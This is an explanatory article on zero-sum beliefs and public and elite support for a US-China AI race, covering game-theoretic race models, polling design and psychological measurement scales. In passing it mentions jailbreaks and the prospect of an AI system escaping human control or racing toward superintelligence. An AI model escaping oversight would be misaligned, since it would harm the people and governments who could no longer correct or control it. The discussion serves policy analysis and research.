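# Zero-sum beliefs and support for an AI race among publics and policymakers

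## What are zero-sum beliefs, and what counts as support for an AI race?

A zero-sum belief is the belief that, in a given situation, one side's gain is another side's loss. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied such beliefs on subjects from international trade to romantic love. These beliefs are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because many arguments for developing it quickly are based on rivalry between states, especially the United States and China. According to these arguments, if one country holds back, the other gains what the first gave up.

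In September 2026, AI executives and President Donald Trump disagreed over whether the United States should slow AI development for safety if China might then catch up. CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), quoted Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, calling the pace of the technology a warning sign that "we need to slow down". Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed. Trump replied a day later that the country was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

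A person with a zero-sum belief about AI sees any ground that China makes up as ground the United States has lost. If the United States slows down alone, it therefore gives ground to China. Leavy takes this view in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). An agreement for both countries to slow down looks no better, because terms that are good for China must be bad for the United States. Someone without the belief can think that both countries would gain from fewer accidents. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over his concerns about AI, reasoned roughly this way when he said it should be easy for the two countries to cooperate on "mutual slowing".

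Trump's answer does not prove that he holds a zero-sum belief. He also said that the people sounding the alarm were "bringing up things that won't happen", and someone who thinks the dangers are small has little reason to slow down, whatever China does. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that losing the American edge would be a "national security threat", which is a fear about what China would do with a lead. Another person might think that everyone would benefit if both countries slowed down, but oppose it because they doubt that either government could check the other's laboratories. Since people can want to race for any of these reasons, their support for a race does not by itself show which of these beliefs they hold.

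### The situation and the belief about it

The vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a zero-sum game, the gains and losses of all sides always add up to zero. Suppose countries A and B dispute fishing waters, and each can send patrol boats or stay away. If only one sends boats, it takes water worth 1 from the other. If both or neither do, the boundary stays where it was. In each cell below, the first number is A's result and the second is B's.

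| | B stays away | B sends boats |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays away** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A sends boats** | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The two countries' payoffs add up to zero in every cell. Each country does better by sending boats, whatever the other does, and neither would gain anything from a treaty under which both stayed away.

A situation is positive-sum if all sides can gain together. Suppose countries A and B each hold laboratory results on a new disease. A country that shares its results loses 1, because it gives up a head start on a vaccine, and the other country gains 3.

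| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | +2, +2 | −1, +3 |
| **A withholds** | +3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Here too, each country does better by withholding, whatever the other does. A gets 3 instead of 2 if B shares, and 0 instead of −1 if B withholds. But if both withhold, each gets 0, when they could have had 2 each by sharing. Both would therefore gain from a treaty they could trust. An observer who saw only that the two countries refused to cooperate could not tell which of the two tables described their situation.

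Andrews Fearon, in *Zero-Sum Mindset & Its Discontents*, a Cambridge psychology thesis, points out that a true zero-sum game rules out mutual loss as well as mutual gain, and that such situations are extremely rare in life, although zero-sum beliefs are not. If the patrol boats cost money or collided, for example, the totals in the first table would fall below zero. A person who fears that uncontrolled AI would harm both Americans and Chinese therefore cannot consistently regard the whole contest as zero-sum. They can still regard parts of it that way, since many real situations have both zero-sum and non-zero-sum parts.

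In *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, a review of the research, Davidai and Tepper (2023) treat these beliefs as subjective, meaning that people may hold them regardless of how resources are actually distributed. They write that people act on what they believe about the structure of a situation, even though the actual structure determines how they ought to act. One survey item in their review asks respondents whether "a stronger Chinese economy means a weaker US economy". Respondents who agree hold a zero-sum belief, but whether the statement is true is a question for economists that the survey can't answer. Calling a belief zero-sum therefore doesn't imply that it is mistaken, and people can also err the other way by expecting shared gains where there are none.

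People may hold zero-sum beliefs about one subject or about nearly everything. *The zero-sum mindset* (2024), a paper by the psychologists Patricia Andrews Fearon and Friedrich Götz, is about the tendency to hold such beliefs across many areas of life. In an interview, UBC Psychology's *New research*, Götz gave an example of the narrower kind, in which someone thinks that one country can prosper only through another's economic losses but that a spouse's promotion is good for both partners. A zero-sum belief about AI and China could therefore be part of a general outlook or limited to that subject.

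Andrews Fearon and Götz also ran experiments in which they presented contests in politics, sports, academia and the job market, varied whether each contest was actually zero-sum, and recorded how people reacted. This design separates people's belief that a contest is zero-sum from whether it is. Researchers can't do the same for AI until they establish whether AI competition is zero-sum, which is disputed.

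A zero-sum belief is also different from competitiveness. Andrews Fearon said in the interview that competitiveness is a drive to succeed, whereas the zero-sum mindset is a belief about how success works. Two candidates can compete hard for work at a firm that has room for both. In the data, people with a strong zero-sum mindset were more willing than others to use cut-throat methods, but also more inclined to avoid competitions altogether. A zero-sum belief about AI therefore need not lead to a wish to race. A citizen who thinks somebody must lose the contest might prefer to stay out of it.

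### The parts of a racing preference

A racing preference is support for policies that put a national lead in AI ahead of caution or agreement with rivals. It has five parts: wanting a national lead, putting speed before safety rules, funding military AI, supporting export controls, and opposing agreements with rivals.

Wanting one's country to lead in AI is the weakest form of support for a race, and polls differ in what they ask. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports how important respondents think it is for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe a poll that asked about "competing with China" as a task for the government. Fewer respondents called this highly important than said the same of keeping AI under human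 control. A person might want American companies to lead the world without seeing China in particular as an opponent. Official language goes further than either question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan begins by declaring "a race to achieve global dominance". Only one country can be first, so the ranking is zero-sum. The benefits of AI may not be, and a person can care about relative gains (how much one side gains compared with its rival) without thinking that everything China gains comes at America's expense.

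Putting speed before safety rules is a view about how to win an AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". Someone who also wants to beat China may reject this method, for instance because they expect a serious accident to set American AI back further than any rule would.

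Support for military AI is harder to define because the term covers so many uses. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, measured support by having respondents rate six uses from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". One use was recommending safe evacuation routes, and another was identifying targets for air strikes. Many people could accept the first and reject the second. Respondents could also rate all six uses highly and still be unwilling to pay for them.

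Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods or technology abroad. In AI, they apply mainly to the advanced chips that developers use to train and run models, and to the equipment for making those chips. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, and former President Joe Biden argued for keeping AI technology from adversaries who might use it for cyberattacks or to strengthen their armed forces.

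Many people who back export controls on chips do not want to race in any other sense. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei, in the essay calling for a slowdown, also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling. In another essay, he listed export controls and transparency laws among the measures that safety advocates had been promoting. On this view, the controls give more time to be careful. Conversely, someone who strongly wants an American advantage could oppose the controls because they doubt that the controls will secure it. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece against Amodei's proposals, disputes that chip controls will lock in such an advantage.

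Trump made an agreement with China two weeks after saying that whoever wins AI wins. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the two governments would create a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. Such a channel does not require either side to slow development, so a government can support it and still want to win. A mutual limit on development would be a much harder test of a government's willingness to stop racing. If a survey asks about "agreements with China" without specifying which kind, the answers will cover both.

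### Why one poll question is not enough

Even if people could only answer yes or no to each of the five parts, there would be 32 possible combinations of answers. A single question sorts respondents into two or three groups, so it merges some common combinations. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported on a Gallup survey in which most Americans thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others, and most also wanted to keep safety rules even if that slowed development. People who hold both views would look like supporters of a race if asked only about the lead, and like opponents if asked only about the rules. The same survey found more support for developing AI with allies than for working alone, so wanting to be ahead of rivals does not necessarily mean wanting to work without partners.

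Survey questions about a goal usually leave out what people would have to give up to reach it. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz describes how the polling firm Change Research added that tradeoff. In the firm's 2025 survey, a majority of voters supported maintaining the American lead and slowing China's progress. When the firm made voters choose in 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even at the risk of ceding the lead to China. The two results are consistent, since people can want the lead without being willing to give up stricter rules for it. Only the forced choice comes close to the dilemma of September 2026.

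A weakness of forced-choice questions is that they tie separate ideas together. The Fox News poll in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) offered voters a choice between a careful approach to manage risks and rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China". Someone who wants fast development for new medicines but is indifferent to China has no good answer, and neither does someone who thinks careful development is how to stay ahead. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, tried to address this by pairing each option with its strongest objection and asking several questions in more than one wording. If the answers change a great deal with the wording, they are weak evidence of a settled preference. A sound measure of support for racing would use a separate question for each part and then check whether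 the answers correlate.

### Whose views, and what kind of evidence

Most of this polling covers the general public rather than policy elites, the people who negotiate treaties and license chip exports or influence those who do. Policy elites include officials, legislators, their staff, and the experts and executives who advise or lobby them. Trump, Johnson and Amodei are in this group, as is David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council and who told the AI companies that they were free to slow down on their own. Their public statements may also be intended to influence negotiations, so they are weaker evidence of belief than answers given in confidence.

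Two kinds of evidence can link a belief to a preference. A correlation shows that people who hold the belief are also more likely to hold the preference, but it doesn't show whether one causes the other or something else causes both. In a survey experiment, researchers show different texts to randomly assigned groups, so they can attribute differences in the groups' answers to the texts.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, reports both a correlation and an experiment. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. This is a correlation, so the fear may produce the support, or a general distrust of new technology may produce both. In the experiment, the researchers randomly varied the features of regulatory schemes and asked respondents to judge them. In all seven countries, people preferred schemes that put safety before innovation,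 and the random variation let the researchers attribute that preference to the features. An experiment on zero-sum beliefs is harder to design. A text saying that China's gains in AI are America's losses may also make China seem more frightening, and if readers then want to race, the cause may be fear rather than the zero-sum belief.

The remaining questions are whether zero-sum beliefs predict racing preferences and whether either can be changed. To answer the first, researchers have to ask the same people about each part of both, then check whether the link holds among people of the same party who judge China equally dangerous. As for the second, changing one would not necessarily change the other. People persuaded that both countries can gain from AI may still want to race because they distrust the Chinese government, and people who come to fear an accident may want to slow down while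 still believing that China's gains are America's losses.

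## Is competition over AI in fact zero-sum?

Researchers can't call zero-sum beliefs about AI a bias until they know whether the competition is zero-sum, because the beliefs are mistaken only where it is not. The two countries are competing over many things, and the answer differs from one to another.

### Which stakes are close to zero-sum

Military advantage comes closest to being zero-sum. If AI helps the American navy track Chinese submarines, the American position improves because the Chinese one gets worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states care about such comparisons because no authority above them guarantees their security. A blog post on bargaining, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), extends the point to every good worth fighting over, since a larger share for one state leaves a smaller share for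 the other. That is true if the good has a fixed size and the states don't destroy part of it by fighting.

Status works the same way, since only one country can be first. However, the United States and China may not want to be first at the same thing. In the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan said that American companies are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do basically any cognitive task a human can. He said Chinese policymakers mainly want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government services. If so, each country could come first in the contest it cares about. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what "winning" would look like.

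Competition over chips is close to zero-sum while supply is short, because a chip in a Chinese data centre can't also be in an American one. Over several years the supply can grow, and attempts to restrict it can make it grow faster. Chan told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that American export controls had slowed Chinese AI laboratories but also pushed China to build its own chip industry. Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas the American company Nvidia had held at least 90% of it before 2023.

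AI models, unlike chips, are computer code. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that people can copy this code without limit and that one person's use doesn't interfere with another's. Americans already benefit from some Chinese models. For example, Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. Knowledge from AI research can be shared in the same way. If a Chinese laboratory used AI to find a cancer drug, American patients could take it too, although the two countries' drug companies might still compete for the profits.

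Avoiding accidents is the clearest shared interest. Chan told Congress that Chinese models are worse than American ones at resisting "jailbreaks", tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. A criminal who wants to attack an American hospital can use whichever model has the weakest protections, so Americans are safer too if Chinese companies improve theirs. Both countries would also suffer if an AI system escaped human control.

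### Relative gains

A deal that benefits both sides can still lead to conflict if each side cares how much the other gets. The political scientist Joseph Grieco made this argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). No world government protects states from one another, so a partner that gains more from a deal today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow. Grieco concluded that a state that expects its partner to gain more will turn down a deal, even one that would make it much better off.

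Even when a deal would make two states richer, they are in a zero-sum game if each dislikes the other's gain as much as it values its own. Suppose a state values a deal at its own gain minus *k* times its rival's gain, where *k* measures how much the rival's gain bothers it. If a deal on AI gives the United States 4 and China 6, the United States values it at 4 − 6*k* and accepts only if *k* is below 2/3. If *k* is 1 for both states, the deal is worth 4 − 6 = −2 to the United States and 6 − 4 = +2 to China. These values add up to zero, as they would for any other deal, because each state counts only the difference between the two gains.

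The same arithmetic applies to disasters. Suppose each country would lose 100 in an AI accident. Preventing it gives each country 100, which at *k* = 1 each values at 100 − 100 = 0. Neither would spend anything to prevent the accident, because it would hurt both equally. Hardly anyone thinks this way about a catastrophe in their own country, so *k* = 1 is an implausible description of what governments want in general. It is more plausible for a narrow question such as who has the better missiles.

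Grieco's own formula is less extreme because it subtracts *k* times the gap between the two gains rather than *k* times the rival's whole gain. The United States would then value the deal at 4 − 2*k* and accept it if *k* was below 2. Preventing a disaster that hits both sides equally would keep its full value of 100 at any *k*, because there is no gap. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, objected that Grieco had also neglected what happens if there is no deal. A state will join an alliance that benefits its ally more if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Goldstein and Salib compare uncontrolled AI to invading aliens. They report that Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985 whether their countries could put aside their differences if aliens invaded, and Gorbachev agreed that they could.

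*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation between two states, but much less when more states are involved. Suppose a third country, India, gets nothing from the deal, and the United States compares itself with the average of its two rivals. That average is 3, so the United States comes out ahead by 1 and accepts the deal, even at *k* = 1. Arguments about AI that mention only the United States and China leave out this possibility, though their focus is partly justified because those two countries lead the field.

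*k* can also change with a state's circumstances. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) uses a game-theoretic model to link states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face. A government may worry much more about a neighbour's missile factories than about its richer farms. For AI, *k* should be high if a lead can be turned into military domination and low if it can't.

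### Why states may race without a zero-sum game

Two countries can end up racing even if both would be better off not racing. The earlier example of the two countries with laboratory results was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each has a reason to defect. The familiar argument that "if we don't build it, then they will" treats AI as such a game. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* explains this argument and then disputes it.

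Suppose the United States and China each choose between careful development and racing. The country that gets advanced AI first gains 10. The other still gains 4, because the technology spreads. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to be first, and if only one races, it is certain to be. Careful development is safe. If either country races, there is a 10% chance of a disaster, in which nobody gains anything and each country loses 10. These are the average results, with the American one first:

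| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 7, 7 | 2.6, 8 |
| **US races** | 8, 2.6 | 5.3, 5.3 |

If China is careful, the United States gets 8 by racing instead of 7, and if China races, the United States gets 5.3 by racing instead of 2.6. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 5.3, when they could both have had 7 by being careful. No zero-sum belief is needed to explain this. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) likewise use a model in which the country that comes second gains something. They found that countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the risks they see in hurrying.

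Now suppose the disaster would cost each country 30 instead of 10, and leave everything else the same.

| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 7, 7 | 0.6, 6 |
| **US races** | 6, 0.6 | 3.3, 3.3 |

If China is careful, the United States now does better by being careful too (7 versus 6). If China races, the United States still does better by racing (3.3 versus 0.6). This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help, but can each catch a rabbit alone. In these tables, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the loss from the disaster exceeds 20, twice the winner's gain.

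If an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to avoid it needs penalties, because each side would gain by cheating. If it is a stag hunt, each side wants to keep the agreement as long as it is confident that the other will. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is a trust dilemma like the stag hunt. In a stag hunt, talk of a race can also bring one about. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now and attribute much of the race narrative to American lobbying. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

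Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also argue that AI looks more like a stag hunt. They start from the fact that many people can use the same model at once, although its owner can exclude some of them, as OpenAI did with users in China. The "stag" is both commercial development that benefits the two countries and the prevention of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. But the fact that many people can use the same model doesn't establish that AI is a stag hunt, because a country can get many of the benefits of AI without its rival's help, while a hunter can't catch the stag alone. And if the disaster is mild enough, as in the first table, each country still gains by racing against a careful opponent.

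#### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up in a race to build a very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

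Suppose that no team knows how capable any of them is. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times the enmity *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n* with *n* teams. The expected gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so each team chooses that level, or total safety if the number is above 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity falls to 1/2, the risk disappears. With five teams at full enmity, the risk is 80%. If two teams know exactly how capable both of them are, the risk at full enmity rises from one half to two thirds.

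Even at full enmity this is not a zero-sum game, because the teams get less in total from a disaster than from a safe win by either team. A state with a *k* of 1 is more hostile than any team in the model. It would count its own win as +1, its rival's win as −1 and a shared disaster as 0, which amounts to an enmity of 2, so it would prefer a disaster to its rival's win. Armstrong and colleagues mention such teams but do not analyze them.

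Their model also never lets a disaster be worse than losing to the most hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, removed that limit. They consider two states that can either race, with a 15% chance of disaster if a racing state wins, or pause to make development safe. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster costs *C*, which can be any size. In the most competitive version, the loser gets nothing. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure how hard the technology is to build, their formulas give two thresholds:

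- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects a race.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A winner-take-all contest is therefore not necessarily zero-sum, and the states in it may still have good reason to stop. But nobody knows the right value of *C*. A government that thinks AI is easy to control will choose a low value and, according to the same formulas, should race. The assumption that a pause removes all danger is also optimistic.

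### The case that the winner takes all

The strongest argument that AI competition is zero-sum, or near it, is that the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every rival. Rendall and colleagues describe this argument, although they oppose racing. AI systems that can do AI research would help build better systems, each generation arriving faster than the last, in a process called an intelligence explosion. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom they quote, think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if development continues without an agreement to slow down. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress.

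The leader could then use its better technology against its rival's nuclear weapons. It might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. If the rival could no longer retaliate, the leader could dictate terms to it and stop it catching up. All the other stakes would then depend on the military one. China might benefit from American medical discoveries, or the United States from Chinese ones, but only as long as the winner allowed it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that even safety depends on being ahead, because a country with a comfortable lead can "cash in" part of it to spend longer making its systems safe.

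One reply is that no lead would be so decisive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other writers expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it makes much difference. New weapons also take time to build and deploy, however clever their designer. This reply is reasonable for technology that people can foresee, but less secure for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare humans who speculate about its military powers to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. But if people can't predict those powers, they can't be confident that a lead would be decisive either.

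Another reply is that even if the lead would be decisive, a rival that expected to be at its opponent's mercy within months would have a strong reason to attack first. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if everyone could see that an intelligence explosion was under way, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

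The country leading the race might also lose control of the system it builds. Racing leaves less time for safety research, and a system that could defeat China's armed forces could also threaten the Americans who made it. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that the assumptions behind the race are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, then racing to build it raises the risk of war and of losing control. It also endangers liberal democracy, because a government with a monopoly on such power could use it against its own citizens.

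The contest over AI would be zero-sum only if a lead were decisive and the risks of war and loss of control were close to nothing. If Fearon is right, the winner would not take all. Even if he is wrong, the contest would not be zero-sum if both countries could lose everything. Some officials may race even if they don't believe the contest is zero-sum. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

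### Three reasons for supporting a race

A person may support a race because they hold a zero-sum belief, because they fear that the rival will cheat, or because they want the technology soon. People with different reasons will answer differently if the questions are specific enough.

| Reason for supporting a race | Would they accept a mutual slowdown with reliable inspections? | Would they welcome a Chinese medical discovery that everyone can use? | Would they still want to hurry if there were no rival? |
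|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum belief | No | No | No |
| Fear of cheating | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hope for the technology | No | Yes | Yes |

If inspectors could look inside every data centre in both countries, someone who fears cheating would accept a mutual slowdown, while someone with a zero-sum belief would still refuse. Goldstein and Salib take the fear of cheating seriously because, if the two governments merely promised to share their best models, either could secretly develop a better one and hand over an inferior version. They propose a joint laboratory with the best researchers from both countries and more computing power than any competitor, so that neither government could easily get ahead on its own. The plan is ambitious for two countries that distrust each other, and it would work only if the joint laboratory stayed ahead of every secret one.

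Hope for AI has little to do with China. A patient with an incurable disease may want faster AI development because it could produce a treatment, and may not mind where it comes from. Goldstein and Salib observe that such benefits also make AI harder to limit than nuclear weapons. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or schools, but one that gives up advanced AI loses cures and wealth as well as weapons. Many people probably support faster AI development for more than one of these reasons.

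## How is zero-sum thinking measured, and what produces it?

Researchers need to measure zero-sum beliefs to find out how many people support an AI race because of them. Psychologists have mostly measured these beliefs using statements about life in general, so their results are only indirect evidence about AI.

### The Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale

Researchers have measured zero-sum thinking in dozens of countries with the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale. People rate eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and their score is the average rating. One statement compares life to a tennis match, which a person can win only if someone else loses. Another is that if one person gets richer, somebody else gets poorer, and a third is that people who do a lot for others lose out.

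The psychologist Joanna Różycka-Tran and her colleagues tested the scale on 1,133 people in Poland. They then gave it to 6,138 people in 37 countries to make sure the belief was "not merely an indigenous Polish phenomenon", as PsyPost's *Belief in a zero sum game* quotes them. Participants with higher scores trusted others less, had lower self-esteem and thought they were worse off than other people.

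Różycka-Tran, Alessandri and colleagues (2018), in *A test of construct isomorphism of the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game*, combined two rounds of surveys covering 11,368 students in 43 countries. The average score for zero-sum belief was 3.66, slightly on the disagreeing side of the midpoint. The Czech Republic had the lowest average and Taiwan the highest.

| Country | Average score (1–7) |
|---|---|
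| Czech Republic | 2.89 |
| United States | 3.30 |
| United Kingdom | 3.55 |
| Japan | 3.78 |
| China | 4.07 |
| Taiwan | 4.34 |

The Chinese average is 0.77 points above the American one, but people within each country differ more than that. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen American student would outscore a randomly chosen Chinese student about 30% of the time. Across all 43 countries, about 8% of the variation in the belief was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. China's political system is an unlikely explanation for its high average, since democratic Taiwan scored higher.

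Poorer countries tend to have higher scores. In the 37-country data, higher national scores also went with fewer civil liberties and worse-functioning governments. But when Różycka-Tran and colleagues analyzed several national characteristics together in the larger, 43-country study, only income per head and individualism were significantly linked to the scores, and an index of democracy was not. Rich countries are often democratic and individualistic, and 43 countries is a small sample for separating these influences. Davidai and Tepper report that countries with higher scores spend more of their budgets on their armed forces, even after researchers control for other national characteristics. This doesn't show that the belief causes the spending, because hostile neighbours give a country reason for both.

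Comparisons between countries have two further weaknesses. All the participants in the 43-country study were students, who may not think like the rest of their country. People in different countries also seem to understand some of the statements differently. For a statement about people's interests being inconsistent with each other, 91% of the variation between countries came from something other than the belief the scale is supposed to measure. The scale is therefore better for comparing Americans with each other than for comparing Americans with Chinese people.

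### General and specific beliefs

Three of the scale's eight statements are about money, and many people agree with those without agreeing with the other five, which are more general. In *Zero-sum mindset and its discontents*, Andrews Fearon, Götz and colleagues (2021) found that 821 Americans agreed much more with the economic statements than with the general ones, by 0.83 standard deviations. A statistical model that treated the two sets as separate beliefs fitted the answers far better than a model with a single belief. They therefore use only the general statements to measure the zero-sum mindset.

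A person may hold a zero-sum belief about one subject because of something they know or fear about it. Someone who expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate all others can see AI as zero-sum while believing that trade, friendship and most of life are not. Conversely, someone with a zero-sum mindset may know enough about trade to make an exception for it. In one experiment that Davidai and Tepper describe, making men feel that society discriminates against men strengthened their belief that women gain at men's expense, but not their general zero-sum beliefs about society.

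Politics also affects which subjects people see as zero-sum. *The politics of zero-sum thinking* found differences between liberals and conservatives, which Davidai and Tepper attribute to what each side feels is under threat. Conservatives tend to see a matter as zero-sum when someone challenges the status quo, and liberals when someone prevents them from changing it. *Zero-sum social identity, not zero-sum economic beliefs, explain voting preference*, a study of the 2024 American presidential election, found that supporters of different parties held zero-sum beliefs about economics to a similar degree. They differed much more in their zero-sum beliefs about social identities, which a survey about the economy alone would have missed.

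Specific zero-sum beliefs can also predict attitudes better than the general mindset does. Andrews Fearon and colleagues asked 455 Americans how far they supported hostile acts against political opponents, such as sending an anonymous threat. A one-standard-deviation increase in the belief that the two political groups' interests conflict was associated with a 0.47-standard-deviation increase in support for such acts, compared with 0.14 for the general mindset. However, someone who agrees that "What is good for liberals means harm for Trump supporters" may just be expressing dislike of one of the groups. A question about whether China's gains in AI hurt America would probably predict support for an AI race better than the general scale does, but it could have the same weakness.

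Even when zero-sum scores correlate with behaviour, other motives may explain the link. Andrews Fearon and colleagues asked 199 people in Britain to imagine that researchers had given their group £100. They could keep the money or put some or all of it into a common pot, which the researchers would multiply by 1.5 and split equally between their group and another. Keeping everything would leave the groups with £100 and £0, while putting everything in would give each of them £75. People with a stronger zero-sum mindset put in less. Andrews Fearon and colleagues designed the task to detect a wish to stay ahead of the other group, but keeping the £100 also gives one's own group the most money, so a selfish person with no zero-sum beliefs would make the same choice.

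### How wording changes the answers

A zero-sum statement about two parties can take four forms. For AI, they might be:

- The stronger China gets in AI, the weaker the United States gets.
- The weaker China gets in AI, the stronger the United States gets.
- The stronger the United States gets in AI, the weaker China gets.
- The weaker the United States gets in AI, the stronger China gets.

Someone who thinks the contest is strictly zero-sum should agree equally with all four statements. In *Asymmetries in Responses to Attitude Statements*, Smithson and Shou (2016) tested similar sets of statements about other topics and found that people rarely agree equally with every version. In the first study, some of the 395 American participants had to choose between the claim that the poor get poorer when the rich get richer and the claim that the poor get richer when the rich get poorer. About 81%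 chose the first. In later studies, people in the United States, Britain, India and China each rated only one version, and the same preference appeared in all four countries.

The effect appears even when the situation really is zero-sum, as with hours of cloud and sunshine in a day. Some participants read that more cloud means less sunshine, and others read that less sunshine means more cloud. The odds of a high rating were 3.5 times greater for the first version.

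One likely reason is that people read such statements as claims about causes. Clouds block the sun, for example, but a lack of sunshine doesn't produce clouds. Smithson and Shou also suggest that people think of gains and losses differently. If your best friend spends more time with someone else, less is left for you, but if your friend spends less time with that person, you may not get the extra time. Similarly, if China fell behind in AI, India might benefit instead of the United States. A person who agrees with only the first statement about AI may therefore believe that China's progress harms America without believing the contest is zero-sum.

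People's answers also depend on who gains. Roberts and Davidai (2022), in *The psychology of asymmetric zero-sum beliefs*, found that people more readily believed that others gained at their expense than that they gained at others' expense. This held in international relations, negotiations, party politics and workplace hierarchies. Some of the studies asked each person about both statements, and others asked separate groups about one statement each. The second design matters because people who see both statements may try to look consistent.

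The same asymmetry affects how Americans think about China. According to the summary in Tolkin's *A Constant Competition*, Americans are more likely to agree that they get poorer when China gets richer than that China gets poorer when they get richer. In a zero-sum contest, each of these statements implies the other. Davidai and Tepper add that Americans are less likely to think China gains at the expense of countries in which Americans have no personal stake. This suggests that many of them are expressing a worry about their own country rather than a belief about how the world economy works. A survey about AI could test for this by asking whether China's gains hurt the United States, whether American gains hurt China, and whether China's gains hurt a third country such as Brazil.

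A simpler problem is that some people tend to agree with whatever they read. All eight statements in the original scale express zero-sum beliefs, so such people get high scores regardless of what they believe. Andrews Fearon and colleagues added two statements with the opposite meaning, which reduced the problem.

### Threat, scarcity and lack of thought

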